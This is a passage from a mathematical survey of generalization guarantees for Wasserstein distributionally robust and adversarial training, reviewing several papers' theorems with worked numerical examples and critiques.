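This result requires more assumptions than Theorem 2. The losses must be bounded, Lipschitz and piecewise differentiable, with gradients that vary in a controlled way within each piece, and the data must come from a continuous distribution. The lower limit $\eta$ is the most restrictive condition. It excludes every constant loss and the hinge loss of any classifier that puts all the data beyond its margin, because that loss has zero gradient on the data. Such a classifier is usually desirable. The bound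 is very sensitive to $\eta$ when the order $p$ is close to 1. With $\eta=0.1$, the factor $1/(q\eta^{q-1})$ is 5 for $p=2$ and 2,000 for $p=1.25$.

Theorem 3 of the same paper treats $p=1$, where an adversary does the most damage by using its whole budget at the points where $f$ is steepest. To first order, this adds $\rho$ times the Lipschitz constant of $f$ to the risk. The increase is the same on $P$ and on the sample, so it cancels from the gap, leaving the ordinary gap and a correction in case few examples lie where the slope is near its maximum. An and Gao therefore assume that the probability of a slope close to the maximum does not vanish too quickly, uniformly over the class.

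The correction has a free exponent $\tau$ between 0 and 1/2. In the proof, the adversary moves the roughly $n^{1-\tau}$ examples with the steepest slopes by a distance $\rho n^\tau$ each. The bound contains a linear term, proportional to $\rho$ and to the gap between the maximum slope and the slope at the least steep of these examples, and a curvature term that grows with $n^\tau$. At a fixed radius, changing $\tau$ to reduce one term can increase the other. If $\tau$ is positive, the curvature term grows with the sample size. If $\tau$ is near 0, the adversary must also move examples with shallow slopes, so the linear term need not shrink.

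If gradients change at a rate of at most 1, then with $\rho=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\tau=1/4$, the curvature part adds 0.8 to the bound on the gap. The simple Lipschitz argument adds only $L\rho=0.1$ when $L=1$. Theorem 3 works well when the slope is almost the same everywhere, or when the radius shrinks as the sample grows.

An and Gao object that Lee and Raginsky's bounds are useful mainly when the radius is not very small, and that they suggest the gap shrinks as the radius grows. This criticism is fair for Theorem 3 and for Theorem 2 with $p>1$, but the bound in Theorem 2 for $p=1$ does not involve the radius. For Lipschitz losses, the $2L\rho$ argument handles small radii for any $p$.

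Which bound is smaller at a given radius depends on the sample size. Suppose that $p=2$, $L=M=\mathrm{diam}=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, and that the remainder in An and Gao's Theorem 4 is $\rho^2=0.01$. The dual-variable term of Theorem 2 falls below this remainder only after about 2.3 billion examples, compared with about 80,000 for the logarithmic version.

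## Bounds with a fixed transport penalty

Training at a fixed radius involves a search over the dual variable $\lambda$ as well as over hypotheses. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, choose $\lambda$ in advance and minimize the average penalized loss

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z_i),$$

with the squared distance as the transport cost.

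By duality, this average is the largest value of $R(Q,f)-\lambda W_2(P_n,Q)^2$ over all distributions $Q$. The adversary can choose any $Q$, but the penalty grows with its distance from $P_n$. The method also allows other transport costs, but the experiments use the squared Euclidean distance between inputs, with an infinite cost for changing labels.

### Why a high penalty makes the search easy

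Computing $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)$ means finding the best destination $z'$, and the loss of a neural network may have many local maxima. If the loss is smooth, a large enough penalty leaves the objective with only one. Suppose the gradient of $f$ with respect to the example is $\kappa$-Lipschitz. Along any straight line, the second derivative of $f$ is then at most $\kappa$, while that of $\lambda\|z'-z\|_2^2$ is $2\lambda$. The second derivative of their difference is at most $\kappa-2\lambda$, so the objective is strictly concave and has a single maximum whenever $\lambda>\kappa/2$. Sinha and colleagues give the threshold as $\kappa$ because they assume only half as much curvature in the transport cost. For $f(z)=z^2$, $\kappa=2$ and the threshold is 1, the value below which the penalized loss of this function was infinite.

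Gradient ascent with step size $1/(2\lambda)$ takes a simple form here:

$$z'\leftarrow z+\frac{\nabla f(z')}{2\lambda}.$$

Each step shrinks the distance to the maximum by a factor of at least $2\lambda/\kappa$. At $\lambda=\kappa$ the distance at least halves with each step, so 15 steps reduce it more than 30,000-fold.

The search can fail completely when $\lambda$ is below the threshold. For example, $f(z)=1-\cos z$ has $\kappa=1$. With $\lambda=0.2$, a search that starts at $z=0$ stays there because the gradient is zero, and it returns a penalized loss of 0. The penalized loss at $z\approx 2.1$ is about 0.62.

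The training loop draws an example, runs the inner search from it, and takes one gradient step on the model's parameters using the loss at the perturbed example. This is a gradient step on the penalized loss because the best perturbed example is unique and shifting it slightly has no first-order effect on the maximum. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the objective falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, down to a floor set by the error of the inner search. For a non-convex model, this guarantees an approximate stationary point, which may not be the global minimum. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

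ReLU networks, whose units compute $\max(0,v)$, have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $\kappa$ exists. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst perturbation within a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, and recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU). The hardness result applies to specially constructed weights and does not establish how hard the problem is for trained networks.

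### A bound for every radius at once

Their Theorem 3 assumes $|f|\le M$. In the notation used so far, it states that with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all $f\in F$, $\rho\ge0$ and $\lambda\ge0$ simultaneously,

$$R_{\rho,2}(P,f)\le\lambda\rho^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t),$$

$$\epsilon_n(t)=\lambda\,b_1\sqrt{\frac Mn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(F,Mu)}\,du+b_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

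The paper writes $\rho$ where this report writes $\rho^2$, and it does not give values for the numerical constants $b_1$ and $b_2$. For $d$ parameters in a bounded set, a corollary replaces the first part of $\epsilon_n(t)$ with $b_1\sqrt{dM/n}$.

The entropy term appears to contain misprints. The factor $\lambda$ does not follow from the proof, and the corollary omits it. The power of $M$ is also wrong, since doubling both $\lambda$ and every loss should double the error. For a fixed $\lambda$ and losses between 0 and $M$, the first step of Lee and Raginsky's proof of Theorem 1 gives a correct error term, $24\,C(F)/\sqrt n+M\sqrt{t/(2n)}$.

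The proof in the appendix also treats $\lambda$ as fixed, although the theorem covers all values at once. That claim can be rescued at a small price. Raising $\lambda$ lowers the penalized loss at every point, so for any level $s$ the sets $\{z:\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)>s\}$ are nested. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between a distribution function and its sample version, therefore applies to all of them together. Integrating over $s$ from 0 to $M$ shows that, for a single $f$, the largest deviation over all $\lambda\ge0$ is less than $M/\sqrt n$ on average. A cover of $F$ at scale $u$ extends this to the whole class, with

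$$\epsilon_n(t)=2u+\frac M{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\log N(F,u)+t\big)}\Big).$$

This version holds for every $\lambda$ and $\rho$ and doesn't require a Lipschitz constant or a bounded example space. For the tanh neuron with ten weights, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it gives an error of about 0.30 at $u=0.01$, compared with 4.6 for the entropy-integral version.

### The certificate and its tight radius

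After training, the right side of the theorem without $\epsilon_n(t)$ is easy to compute for any radius. Sinha and colleagues call it a certificate. Let $T(Z_i)$ be the best destination for the $i$-th example, and define the achieved radius $\hat\rho$ by

$$\hat\rho^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n d\big(Z_i,T(Z_i)\big)^2.$$

At $\rho=\hat\rho$ the penalty terms cancel, and the certificate equals the average loss on the perturbed examples. It also equals the robust risk on the sample, because the perturbed sample lies on the boundary of the ball and attains the dual upper bound. The certificate is linear in the budget $\rho^2$, with slope $\lambda$. This line touches the concave robust-risk curve at $\hat\rho^2$ and never falls below it.

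For $f(z)=z^2$ on data with mean square 1, a penalty of $\lambda=11$ gives $\hat\rho=0.1$:

| Radius $\rho$ | Robust risk on the sample, $(1+\rho)^2$ | Certificate, $11\rho^2+1.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.85 |

The certificate is tight only with respect to the sample, and a guarantee on $P$ still needs $\epsilon_n(t)$. Another theorem shows that the achieved budget on the sample approximates the corresponding budget on $P$ for all parameters at once, with an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to logarithmic factors.

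Sinha and colleagues concede that their covering-number bounds may be too large for security-critical use, and suggest computing the certificate on test examples instead. As stated, this bounds the worst-case loss only on those examples. If the test set is a fresh sample from $P$, it also leads to a guarantee on $P$ without covering numbers, because the trained model does not depend on the test data. With $M=1$ and 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 0.012 at 95% confidence for one $\lambda$ chosen in advance. Allowing any $\lambda$ adds at most another 0.01, by the nesting argument. Covering numbers are therefore not needed to assess a single finished model, though they are still useful for showing in advance that training will generalize.

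### The 2018 experiments

The paper appeared at ICLR 2018 with three sets of experiments. The first used two-dimensional normal data, labelled by whether a point lies outside a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, with points near the circle removed. A network with hidden layers of four and two units, trained with $\lambda=2$, learned a nearly circular boundary with ELUs and a visibly lopsided one with ReLUs. Near the achieved radius, the certificate nearly matched the worst-case loss on test data, although the plotted certificate omits $\epsilon_n(t)$.

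The second experiment trained a convolutional ELU network on the MNIST handwritten digits, with $\lambda\approx0.37$. The competing adversarial methods used a pointwise attack size equal to the achieved radius. Every method reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. Under both Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ iterated gradient attacks, all the adversarially trained models made fewer errors than the ordinary one, and the fixed-penalty model made the fewest.

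The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. At half the penalty, the inner search was no longer concave for over 10% of the training data, and the methods became harder to distinguish. Compared with models trained for $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a large budget, the fixed-penalty model did better on imperceptible attacks and worse on large ones. Sinha and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic for large perturbations. Even at the original penalty, the search was concave for only 98% of the training data. If the search misses the best destination for some examples, the computed certificate is too low.

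The third experiment used cart-pole, a control task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. During training, the procedure shifted the robust agent's next state in a harmful direction, subject to a transport penalty. Both agents were then tested for 1,000 episodes of at most 400 steps under altered physics.

| Test environment | Ordinary agent, mean steps | Robust agent, mean steps |
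|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times stronger | 189.8 | 398.5 |

In the three easier environments, both agents reached 400 steps. These are the largest gains in the paper, but the covering-number theorem does not apply to them because it assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution. The comparison included no other adversarial method because no matching attack size was available.

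### Choosing λ when the radius matters

A user who fixes $\lambda$ learns the radius only after training, and the radius differs between hypotheses. For $f(z)=az^2$ on the same data, the radius is $\hat\rho=a/(\lambda-a)$, so at $\lambda=11$ it is 0.1 for $a=1$ and 0.83 for $a=5$.

The selected hypothesis is also not necessarily the best one at its own achieved radius. In the two-hypothesis example with $p=1$, $f_0$ always has loss 1, $f_1$ has loss 100 for $z \ge 1$, and the largest of the ten training points is 0.9. At $\lambda=950$, moving that point to 1 raises the loss of $f_1$ by 100 and incurs a penalty of 95, so the average penalized loss of $f_1$ is 0.5. Training selects $f_1$ because the average for $f_0$ is 1. The adversary has moved a tenth of the mass a distance of 0.1, so the achieved radius is 0.01. At that radius, the robust risk is 10 for $f_1$ and 1 for $f_0$.

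A search over $\lambda$ recovers the fixed-radius solution. Robust training at radius $\rho$ minimizes $\lambda\rho^p$ plus the average penalized loss over both $f$ and $\lambda$, so the $f$ it finds also solves the fixed-penalty problem at the optimal $\hat\lambda$. Lee and Raginsky therefore suggest running the fixed-penalty method on a fine grid of $\lambda$ values from 0 to $L/\rho^{p-1}$, an interval that contains $\hat\lambda$ when the losses are $L$-Lipschitz. After each run, the user adds $\lambda\rho^p$ to the average penalized loss and keeps the model with the smallest total.

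If the grid has spacing $v$, rounding $\hat\lambda$ up to the next grid point adds at most $v\rho^p$ to the total. Coming within $\tau$ of the smallest robust risk on the sample therefore takes about $L\rho/\tau$ runs for any order $p$. For $L=1$, $\rho=0.1$, $\tau=0.01$ and $p=2$, ten runs at $\lambda=1,\dots,10$ are enough, provided each run reaches its global minimum. If $\kappa=4$, the inner maximization problem is strictly concave only for the eight values of $\lambda$ above 2.

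### Other transport costs

Birrell and Shen return to the fixed-radius problem and extend the guarantees to costs that are not powers of a distance. Their main example is a soft constraint, in which moving an input by up to $\delta$ has zero cost, moving it by $\delta+t$ has cost $\psi(t)$, and changing the label has infinite cost. Earlier experiments had found that such costs can improve adversarial training, but existing guarantees did not cover them. With $\delta=0$ and $\psi(t)=t^p$, the soft constraint reduces to the Wasserstein cost for an adversary who changes only inputs.

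The proof treats large values of $\lambda$ together, as in the Wasserstein case, but the pointwise adversarial loss of size $\delta$ now takes the place of the loss itself. A destination at distance $\delta+t$ lies $t$ beyond the edge of the free ball, so for an $L$-Lipschitz loss the adversary's extra gain is at most $\sup_{t\ge0}\{Lt-\lambda\psi(t)\}$. The faster this falls as $\lambda$ grows, the smaller the grid needed for the remaining values:

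| Cost beyond the free ball, $\psi(t)$ | Complexity added by $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| $\alpha t^q$ with $q>1$ | about that of $q$ parameters |
| $\alpha t^q+\beta t$ with $q>1$ | about that of one parameter |
| $\alpha(e^{bt}-1)$ | about that of one parameter |
| infinite for $t>0$ (a pointwise attack) | none |

In the second and third cases, the transport cost rises at a positive rate from the edge of the ball, so the adversary never leaves the ball once $\lambda$ exceeds a finite threshold.

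Dudley's integral and McDiarmid's inequality then bound the excess robust risk by $4D_n+s$ with probability at least $1-e^{-s^2n/(2M^2)}$, where $D_n$ is $12/\sqrt n$ times the entropy integral of the joint cover. If training stops short of the minimum, the bound increases by the shortfall. The bound depends on the hypothesis class only through its supremum-norm covering numbers. The theorem requires losses between 0 and $M$ that are uniformly Lipschitz in the input, a convex input space, and an upper limit on all finite transport costs.

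Birrell and Shen also work out $D_n$ for parameters in a unit ball. For the tanh neuron with ten weights, $4D_n$ falls below the largest loss after about 184,000 examples under a pointwise attack, and after about 356,000 under a soft constraint with $\delta=0.1$ and $\psi(t)=t^2+t$.

A second group of theorems covers an adversary who first reweights the examples and then moves them, with a shared budget for both. The reweighting cost is an $f$-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These results apply only to classification and weaken when some label is rare. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the error terms contain the factor $e^c/p_0$, where $c$ is the largest finite transport cost and $p_0$ must be below the frequency of the rarest label. If that label makes up 1% of the data, then setting $p_0=0.005$ and $c=1$ gives a factor of about 544. It then takes about 44 million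 examples for one of the concentration terms to fall to a tenth of the largest loss at 95% confidence.

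## Radii chosen to cover sampling error

The bounds so far take the radius $\rho$ as given, because it stands for the strength of an attack or the size of a shift after training. They compare the robust risk on the sample with the robust risk on $P$ at the same radius. A different guarantee uses the ball only to make up for the finite sample. There is no attacker, the radius $\rho_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, and the aim is that with high probability

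$$R(P,f)\le R_{\rho_n,p}(P_n,f)\quad\text{for every }f\in F,$$

perhaps with a small remainder on the right. An and Gao call the fixed-radius setting adversarial and the shrinking-radius setting stochastic.

The quadratic loss $f(z)=z^2$ with $p=2$ shows the difference. Suppose again that the mean square is 1 on $P$ and 0.98 on the sample. The robust risk on the sample is $(\sqrt{0.98}+\rho)^2$, which reaches the true risk of 1 once $\rho$ is about 0.01. That radius covers the sampling error but not an attacker with radius 0.1, who can raise the risk on $P$ to 1.21. For the robust risk on the sample to reach 1.21, the training radius must be about 0.11.

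An ordinary uniform bound adds the same margin to the sample risk of every hypothesis. In the stochastic guarantee, the margin is how much an adversary with radius $\rho_n$ can raise the sample risk, so it is smaller for hypotheses whose loss varies less.

### A ball large enough to contain P

Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, traces the first guarantee of this kind to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who choose $\rho_n$ large enough that $W_p(P_n,P)\le\rho_n$ with high probability. When this inequality holds, the ball contains $P$, so the robust risk on the sample is at least $R(P,f)$ for every loss function $f$. The bound has no remainder term, and its proof needs no covering number.

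To cover sampling error, the radius must be of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the data. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so the radius would be about $60{,}000^{-1/784}\approx0.99$, ignoring constants. Halving it would take $2^{784}\approx10^{236}$ times as many images.

A better concentration inequality would not help in general. Suppose 60,000 training examples are drawn uniformly from the unit cube in 784 dimensions, with distance measured by the largest change in any coordinate, so the diameter is 1. The points within 0.49 of some training example fill a volume of at most $60{,}000\times0.98^{784}\approx0.008$. More than 99% of the cube is therefore farther than 0.49 from every training example, and $W_1(P_n,P)$ is at least 0.48 for every possible sample.

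The guarantee does not require the ball to contain $P$. For $p=1$, the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in mean between the two distributions over all 1-Lipschitz functions. A ball that contains $P$ protects against sampling error in the means of all these functions, but the learner needs this protection only for the losses in $F$. Blanchet and colleagues, whose work Gao reviews, require only that the ball contain some distribution that shares an optimal hypothesis with $P$. A radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is then enough, but their result holds only in the limit as $n$ grows with $d$ fixed.

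### Transport-information inequalities

Gao obtains a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ for finite samples by assuming that $P$ satisfies a transport-information inequality. This says that for some constant $K$ and every distribution $Q$,

$$W_p(Q,P)\le\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbf{E}_Q\Big[\log\frac{dQ}{dP}\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right determines how likely data from $P$ are to look like data from $Q$. For a sample of size $n$, this probability is roughly $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$. For the sample to understate the risk of $f$ by $e$, it must look like a sample from some $Q$ on which the risk is lower by $e$. If every such $Q$ is at least a distance $w$ from $P$, the divergence is at least $w^2/K$ by the inequality, so the probability of this error is at most $e^{-nw^2/K}$.

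Setting this probability to $e^{-t}$ gives $w=\sqrt{Kt/n}$. So with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the empirical risk is below the true risk by at most the largest drop in risk that can result from moving $P$ a distance of up to $\sqrt{Kt/n}$. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, that drop is at most $L\sqrt{Kt/n}$. This bound depends on the dimension of the data only through $K$.

For $p=1$ the assumption is mild. It holds exactly when $\mathbf{E}[e^{a\|Z\|^2}]$ is finite for some $a>0$, and Gao gives $K=2\,\mathrm{diam}^2$ for bounded data. Pinsker's inequality improves this to $K=\mathrm{diam}^2/2$, and the bound for a single Lipschitz loss is then the same as Hoeffding's. The method improves on Hoeffding's inequality when the data are unbounded, or when $p=2$ and the root mean square gradient replaces the Lipschitz constant.

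For $p=2$ the assumption excludes many ordinary data sets. Let $P$ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $Q$ be $P$ with a small mass $\eta$ moved from one point to the other. Then $W_2(Q,P)=\sqrt\eta$, while the divergence is about $2\eta^2$, so no constant $K$ works for all $\eta$. The same happens whenever a gap separates two parts of the data, for example when a label has two possible values.

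A smooth loss on the same two points shows why this exclusion matters. Let $f(z)=3z^2-2z^3$ between 0 and 1 and be constant outside that interval, so that the loss rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both data points. If 49.5% of a sample of 10,000 lies at 1, one standard deviation below the expected half, the sample risk is 0.005 too low. An adversary can close this gap only by moving mass away from 0, and a move of length $s$ raises the loss by at most $3s^2$. With $p=2$, the risk therefore rises by at most $3\rho^2$.

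| Sample size | Shortfall in risk | Radius needed, $p=1$ | Radius needed, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0044 | at least 0.041 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00044 | at least 0.013 |

For $p=2$ the necessary radius falls only as $n^{-1/4}$, although the data are one-dimensional and the loss is smooth.

### From one loss to a class

To cover all hypotheses at once, Gao takes a finite cover of the parameter set $\Theta$ at scale $1/n$ and applies the single-loss bound to each centre. This requires losses that are Lipschitz in the parameters. The covering number $N(\Theta,1/n)$ enters through the radius,

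$$\rho_n=\sqrt{\frac{K\big(t+\log N(\Theta,1/n)\big)}{n}},$$

and rounding to the nearest centre adds a remainder of order $1/n$.

This argument bounds how far the risk can fall around $P$, but training depends on how far it can rise around the sample, so one step is still missing. For $p=1$, Gao assumes an unbounded example space on which every loss attains its Lipschitz constant at infinity. Both changes are then controlled by $\rho_n$ times that constant. On a bounded space the robust risk may rise by less, so the guarantee covers Lipschitz regularization but not necessarily Wasserstein training. For $p=2$, if the losses have Lipschitz gradients, both changes are close to $\rho_n$ times the root mean square gradient. Gao also needs a bound on how heavy-tailed the gradients are, and the remainder is then of order $k/n$ for $k$ parameters, up to logarithms.

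With ten parameters in a unit ball, 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and $K=\mathrm{diam}^2/2$, the radius is about $0.07\,\mathrm{diam}$. For eleven-dimensional data, such as ten inputs and a label, the containment argument gives 0.43 before constants. The radius now depends on the number of parameters rather than directly on the dimension of the data. A linear classifier on MNIST has 784 weights and needs a radius of about $0.28\,\mathrm{diam}$. For a network with a million weights trained on the same images, the radius is almost ten times the diameter, so the guarantee is vacuous.

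Gao also has a version that replaces the covering number with a local Rademacher complexity, computed only over losses scaled down to have small variation. This makes the radius independent of dimension in several examples, including linear and kernel predictors. It is consistent with the column example, where the Rademacher complexity could not control the gap between robust risks, because every loss there has an ordinary risk of 0 and the stochastic guarantee therefore holds at any radius.

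### Kinks and dependent data

Theorems 1 and 2 of An and Gao extend these guarantees to losses with kinks and to any order between 1 and 2. The losses must satisfy the smoothness conditions of An and Gao's fixed-radius theorems and also be Lipschitz in the parameters. For independent data and $p=1$, Theorem 2 uses the same radius as before, with the log covering number of the parameter set inside the square root. For principal component analysis with $k$ directions in $d$ dimensions, that logarithm is at most $kd\log(1+2n)$, whereas an earlier bound grew exponentially in $d$.

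For $p>1$, Theorem 1 enlarges the radius by the factor

$$\Big(1-2\mathfrak R_n(\widetilde G)-(L/\eta)^q\sqrt{\tfrac{t}{2n}}\Big)^{-1/q},\qquad q=\frac p{p-1},$$

where $\widetilde G$ contains the functions $\|\nabla f\|^q$ divided by their means, and $\eta$ is the lower limit on gradient norms from the fixed-radius theorem. The factor allows for error in estimating gradient norms from the sample. If $p=2$ and $L/\eta=10$, the expression in brackets is negative below about 15,000 examples at 95% confidence, even when the complexity term is zero, and the theorem does not apply.

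The remainders that persist at a fixed radius shrink here as $n$ grows, because $\rho_n$ shrinks. With $p=2$, Lipschitz gradients and data that do not cluster at kinks, the remainder is of order $1/n$ up to logarithmic factors. For $p=1$, the remainder depends on how often the slope is close to its maximum. If the slope has a positive density at its maximum, the remainder is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is still smaller than the radius.

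An and Gao apply the transport inequality to the joint distribution of the whole sample, so the examples need not be independent. For a Markov chain with light enough tails, the radius is again of order $1/\sqrt n$ when $p=1$. Their guarantees also hold for an adversary who must move each training example as a whole, under a shared budget.

### Linear decision rules

A linear model depends on its input $x$ only through $\beta\cdot x$, and Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this to revive the containment argument. Their loss depends on an example only through $y\,\beta\cdot x$, and the adversary cannot change labels. Moving $x$ by a vector $v$ changes $\beta\cdot x$ by at most $\|\beta\|_*\|v\|$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and some direction of $v$ attains this limit. So as the distribution of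 examples ranges over the Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$, the distribution of $y\,\beta\cdot x$ ranges over exactly the one-dimensional ball of radius $\rho\|\beta\|_*$.

The ball therefore only has to contain the one-dimensional distribution of $y\,\beta\cdot x$ under $P$. For $p=1$, a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, however many coordinates $x$ has. The data must have light tails, and the vectors $\beta$ must be bounded and bounded away from 0, because the projected ball shrinks to a point as $\beta$ approaches 0. When the ball contains the distribution, the worst case over the ball bounds any function of that distribution, so the result also covers criteria other than the mean, such as the average of the worst 5% of losses.

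This holds for one fixed $\beta$. Wu and colleagues also apply it to the trained $\hat\beta$, which is invalid because $\hat\beta$ depends on the sample. Their union bound fixes this by covering the set of allowed $\beta$ at scale $1/n$. For $k$ coefficients and $p=1$, the radius grows to order $\sqrt{k\log n/n}$, with a remainder of order $1/n$, so the bound again depends on the number of coefficients and therefore on the dimension.

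Wu and colleagues claim the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for every order $p$. This cannot be right in general for $p>1$, because the two-point example satisfies their assumptions but requires a radius of order $n^{-1/4}$ when $p=2$.

### Guarantees without a remainder

Le and Malick prove that $R(P,f)\le R_{\rho,p}(P_n,f)$ for all $f\in F$. The bound has no remainder term, as in the containment argument, but its radius does not depend on the dimension of the data. The proof uses neither gradients nor a transport-information inequality. It assumes that the example space is compact, the losses are continuous, and $F$ is compact in the supremum norm with a finite entropy integral. Networks with ReLU units or max-pooling can satisfy these conditions.

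The proof turns sampling error into a shortage of transport budget. Write $b=\rho^p$ for the budget, and suppose that for every $f$ and every $\lambda\ge\lambda_{\rm low}>0$, the expected penalized loss on $P$ exceeds its sample average by at most $\lambda\alpha/\sqrt n$. Then

$$\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z_i)\ \ge\ \lambda\Big(b-\frac\alpha{\sqrt n}\Big)+\mathbf{E}_P\big[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z)\big].$$

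If the optimal $\lambda$ on the sample is at least $\lambda_{\rm low}$, the left side at that value is the robust risk on the sample with budget $b$. The right side is at least the robust risk on $P$ with budget $b-\alpha/\sqrt n$, which is never below the ordinary risk. The covering numbers enter through $\alpha$. If the losses are at most $M$ in size,

$$\alpha=48\Big(M+\frac1{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)\Big(C(F)+\frac2{\lambda_{\rm low}}\Big)+\frac{2M}{\lambda_{\rm low}}\sqrt{2\log\frac2\delta}.$$

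The paper describes the radius as of order $1/\sqrt n$, but this limit applies to the transport cost $b$, so the Wasserstein radius is of order $n^{-1/(2p)}$. For $p=2$ this is $n^{-1/4}$, the rate that the two-point example requires.

Without a lower limit on $\lambda$, a slightly larger radius might raise the robust risk too little to cover the sampling error. This happens once the adversary has moved nearly all the mass to points where the loss is largest. Le and Malick define the critical radius as the smallest value, over losses in the class, of the mean transport cost from an example to the nearest point where that loss is largest. They show that a suitable $\lambda_{\rm low}$ exists if the critical radius is positive, but give no general formula for it.

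A constant loss makes the critical radius 0, because every point is already a maximum. Logistic regression with all weights at 0 has a constant loss of $\log2$, and a network that gives every class the same score has a constant cross-entropy loss. The theorem applies to such models only if the parameter set excludes these cases. The logistic regression result requires $\|\theta\|^2\ge\omega>0$, and its lower limit on $\lambda$ falls exponentially with the size of the data and the weights.

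The theorem also requires a large sample. Even with $M=C(F)=1$, $\lambda_{\rm low}=1/2$ and a critical radius of 1, $\alpha$ is about 730 at 95% confidence, and the theorem applies only with more than about 14 million examples.

### Attacks and sampling error together

A deployed model may be attacked and also have been trained on a finite sample. The displayed inequality of Le and Malick covers this case. To account for sampling error, we add $\alpha/\sqrt n$ to the attacker's budget $b$. Training with budget $b+\alpha/\sqrt n$ then bounds the robust risk on $P$ with budget $b$, as long as the training budget stays well below the critical radius.

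*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate radius for each error. The adversary first moves the sample to some $Q$ with $W_p(P_n,Q)\le\rho$, and then replaces $Q$ by any $P'$ with $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')\le\gamma$. The second step is meant to cover sampling error, but it would not be enough alone. If $P$ is continuous, $\mathrm{KL}(P_n\,\|\,P)$ is infinite, so some transport must first spread out the sample points.

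Let $L_{\rho,\gamma}(P_n,f)$ be the largest risk over all such $P'$. Their main theorem covers pointwise attacks of size $\varepsilon$ on $P$. For any extra radius $s>0$, every $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbf{E}_P\Big[\max_{d(z,z')\le\varepsilon}f(z')\Big]\le L_{\varepsilon+s,\gamma}(P_n,f)$$

with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\gamma n}\Big(\frac4v\Big)^{m(v)},\qquad v=\Big(\frac{s}{\mathrm{diam}+1}\Big)^p.$$

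Here $m(v)$ is the number of balls of radius $v$ needed to cover the example space. The proof shows that the enlarged set contains $P$, so the bound does not depend on the richness of $F$, but it is again subject to the curse of dimensionality.

Liu and colleagues reply that images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 13 for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10, but these dimensions are still too high for the bound to be useful. Their experiments use $p=1$, $\gamma=0.1$ and a radius of $8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With 50,000 training images, the probability in the bound is positive only if about 900 balls can cover the data, even if the whole radius is used to cover sampling error. If CIFAR-10 filled a 26-dimensional ball of diameter 1, the cover would need more than $10^{39}$ balls. For MNIST, the original containment argument still gives a radius of 0.43 before constants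 at 13 dimensions.

The training method minimizes a milder loss than the one in the theorem. In the theorem, a divergence budget of $\gamma$ lets $P'$ put a fraction $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of its mass anywhere, even all on the single worst point in the space. At $\gamma=0.1$ this fraction is 9.5%. The algorithm instead perturbs each training image under a transport penalty and then reweights only these perturbed images. If one image in a batch of ten has loss 1 and the others have loss 0, reweighting at $\gamma=0.1$ raises that image's weight from 10% to about 28%. The experiments therefore test the idea of a second budget, but not the theorem's guarantee.

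They measure robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then declines. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, three times per method, each time for 200 passes over CIFAR-10. They attacked the test images with ten gradient steps of total size $8/255$.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Best accuracy under attack | Final accuracy under attack |
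|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise adversarial training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Wasserstein only | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
| KL with a different attack set | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Wasserstein with KL | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Adding the divergence budget to Wasserstein training cuts the decline from 6.6 to 3.4 percentage points. On a larger network, a WideResNet, the decline shrinks from 6.8 to 2.6 points. The effect is weaker on CIFAR-100, where the decline shrinks from 7.3 to 5.9 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks, the combined method reaches 44.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42.8% for Wasserstein training alone.

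The combined method's accuracy under attack declines less partly because it peaks lower. Its best checkpoint is 1.3 points less accurate under attack than the best checkpoint of plain Wasserstein training, so a user who can stop training at the right moment does better without the second budget. A larger $\gamma$ reduces overfitting further but lowers accuracy on clean images, to 80.4% at $\gamma=0.2$.

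## Pointwise attacks as Wasserstein perturbations

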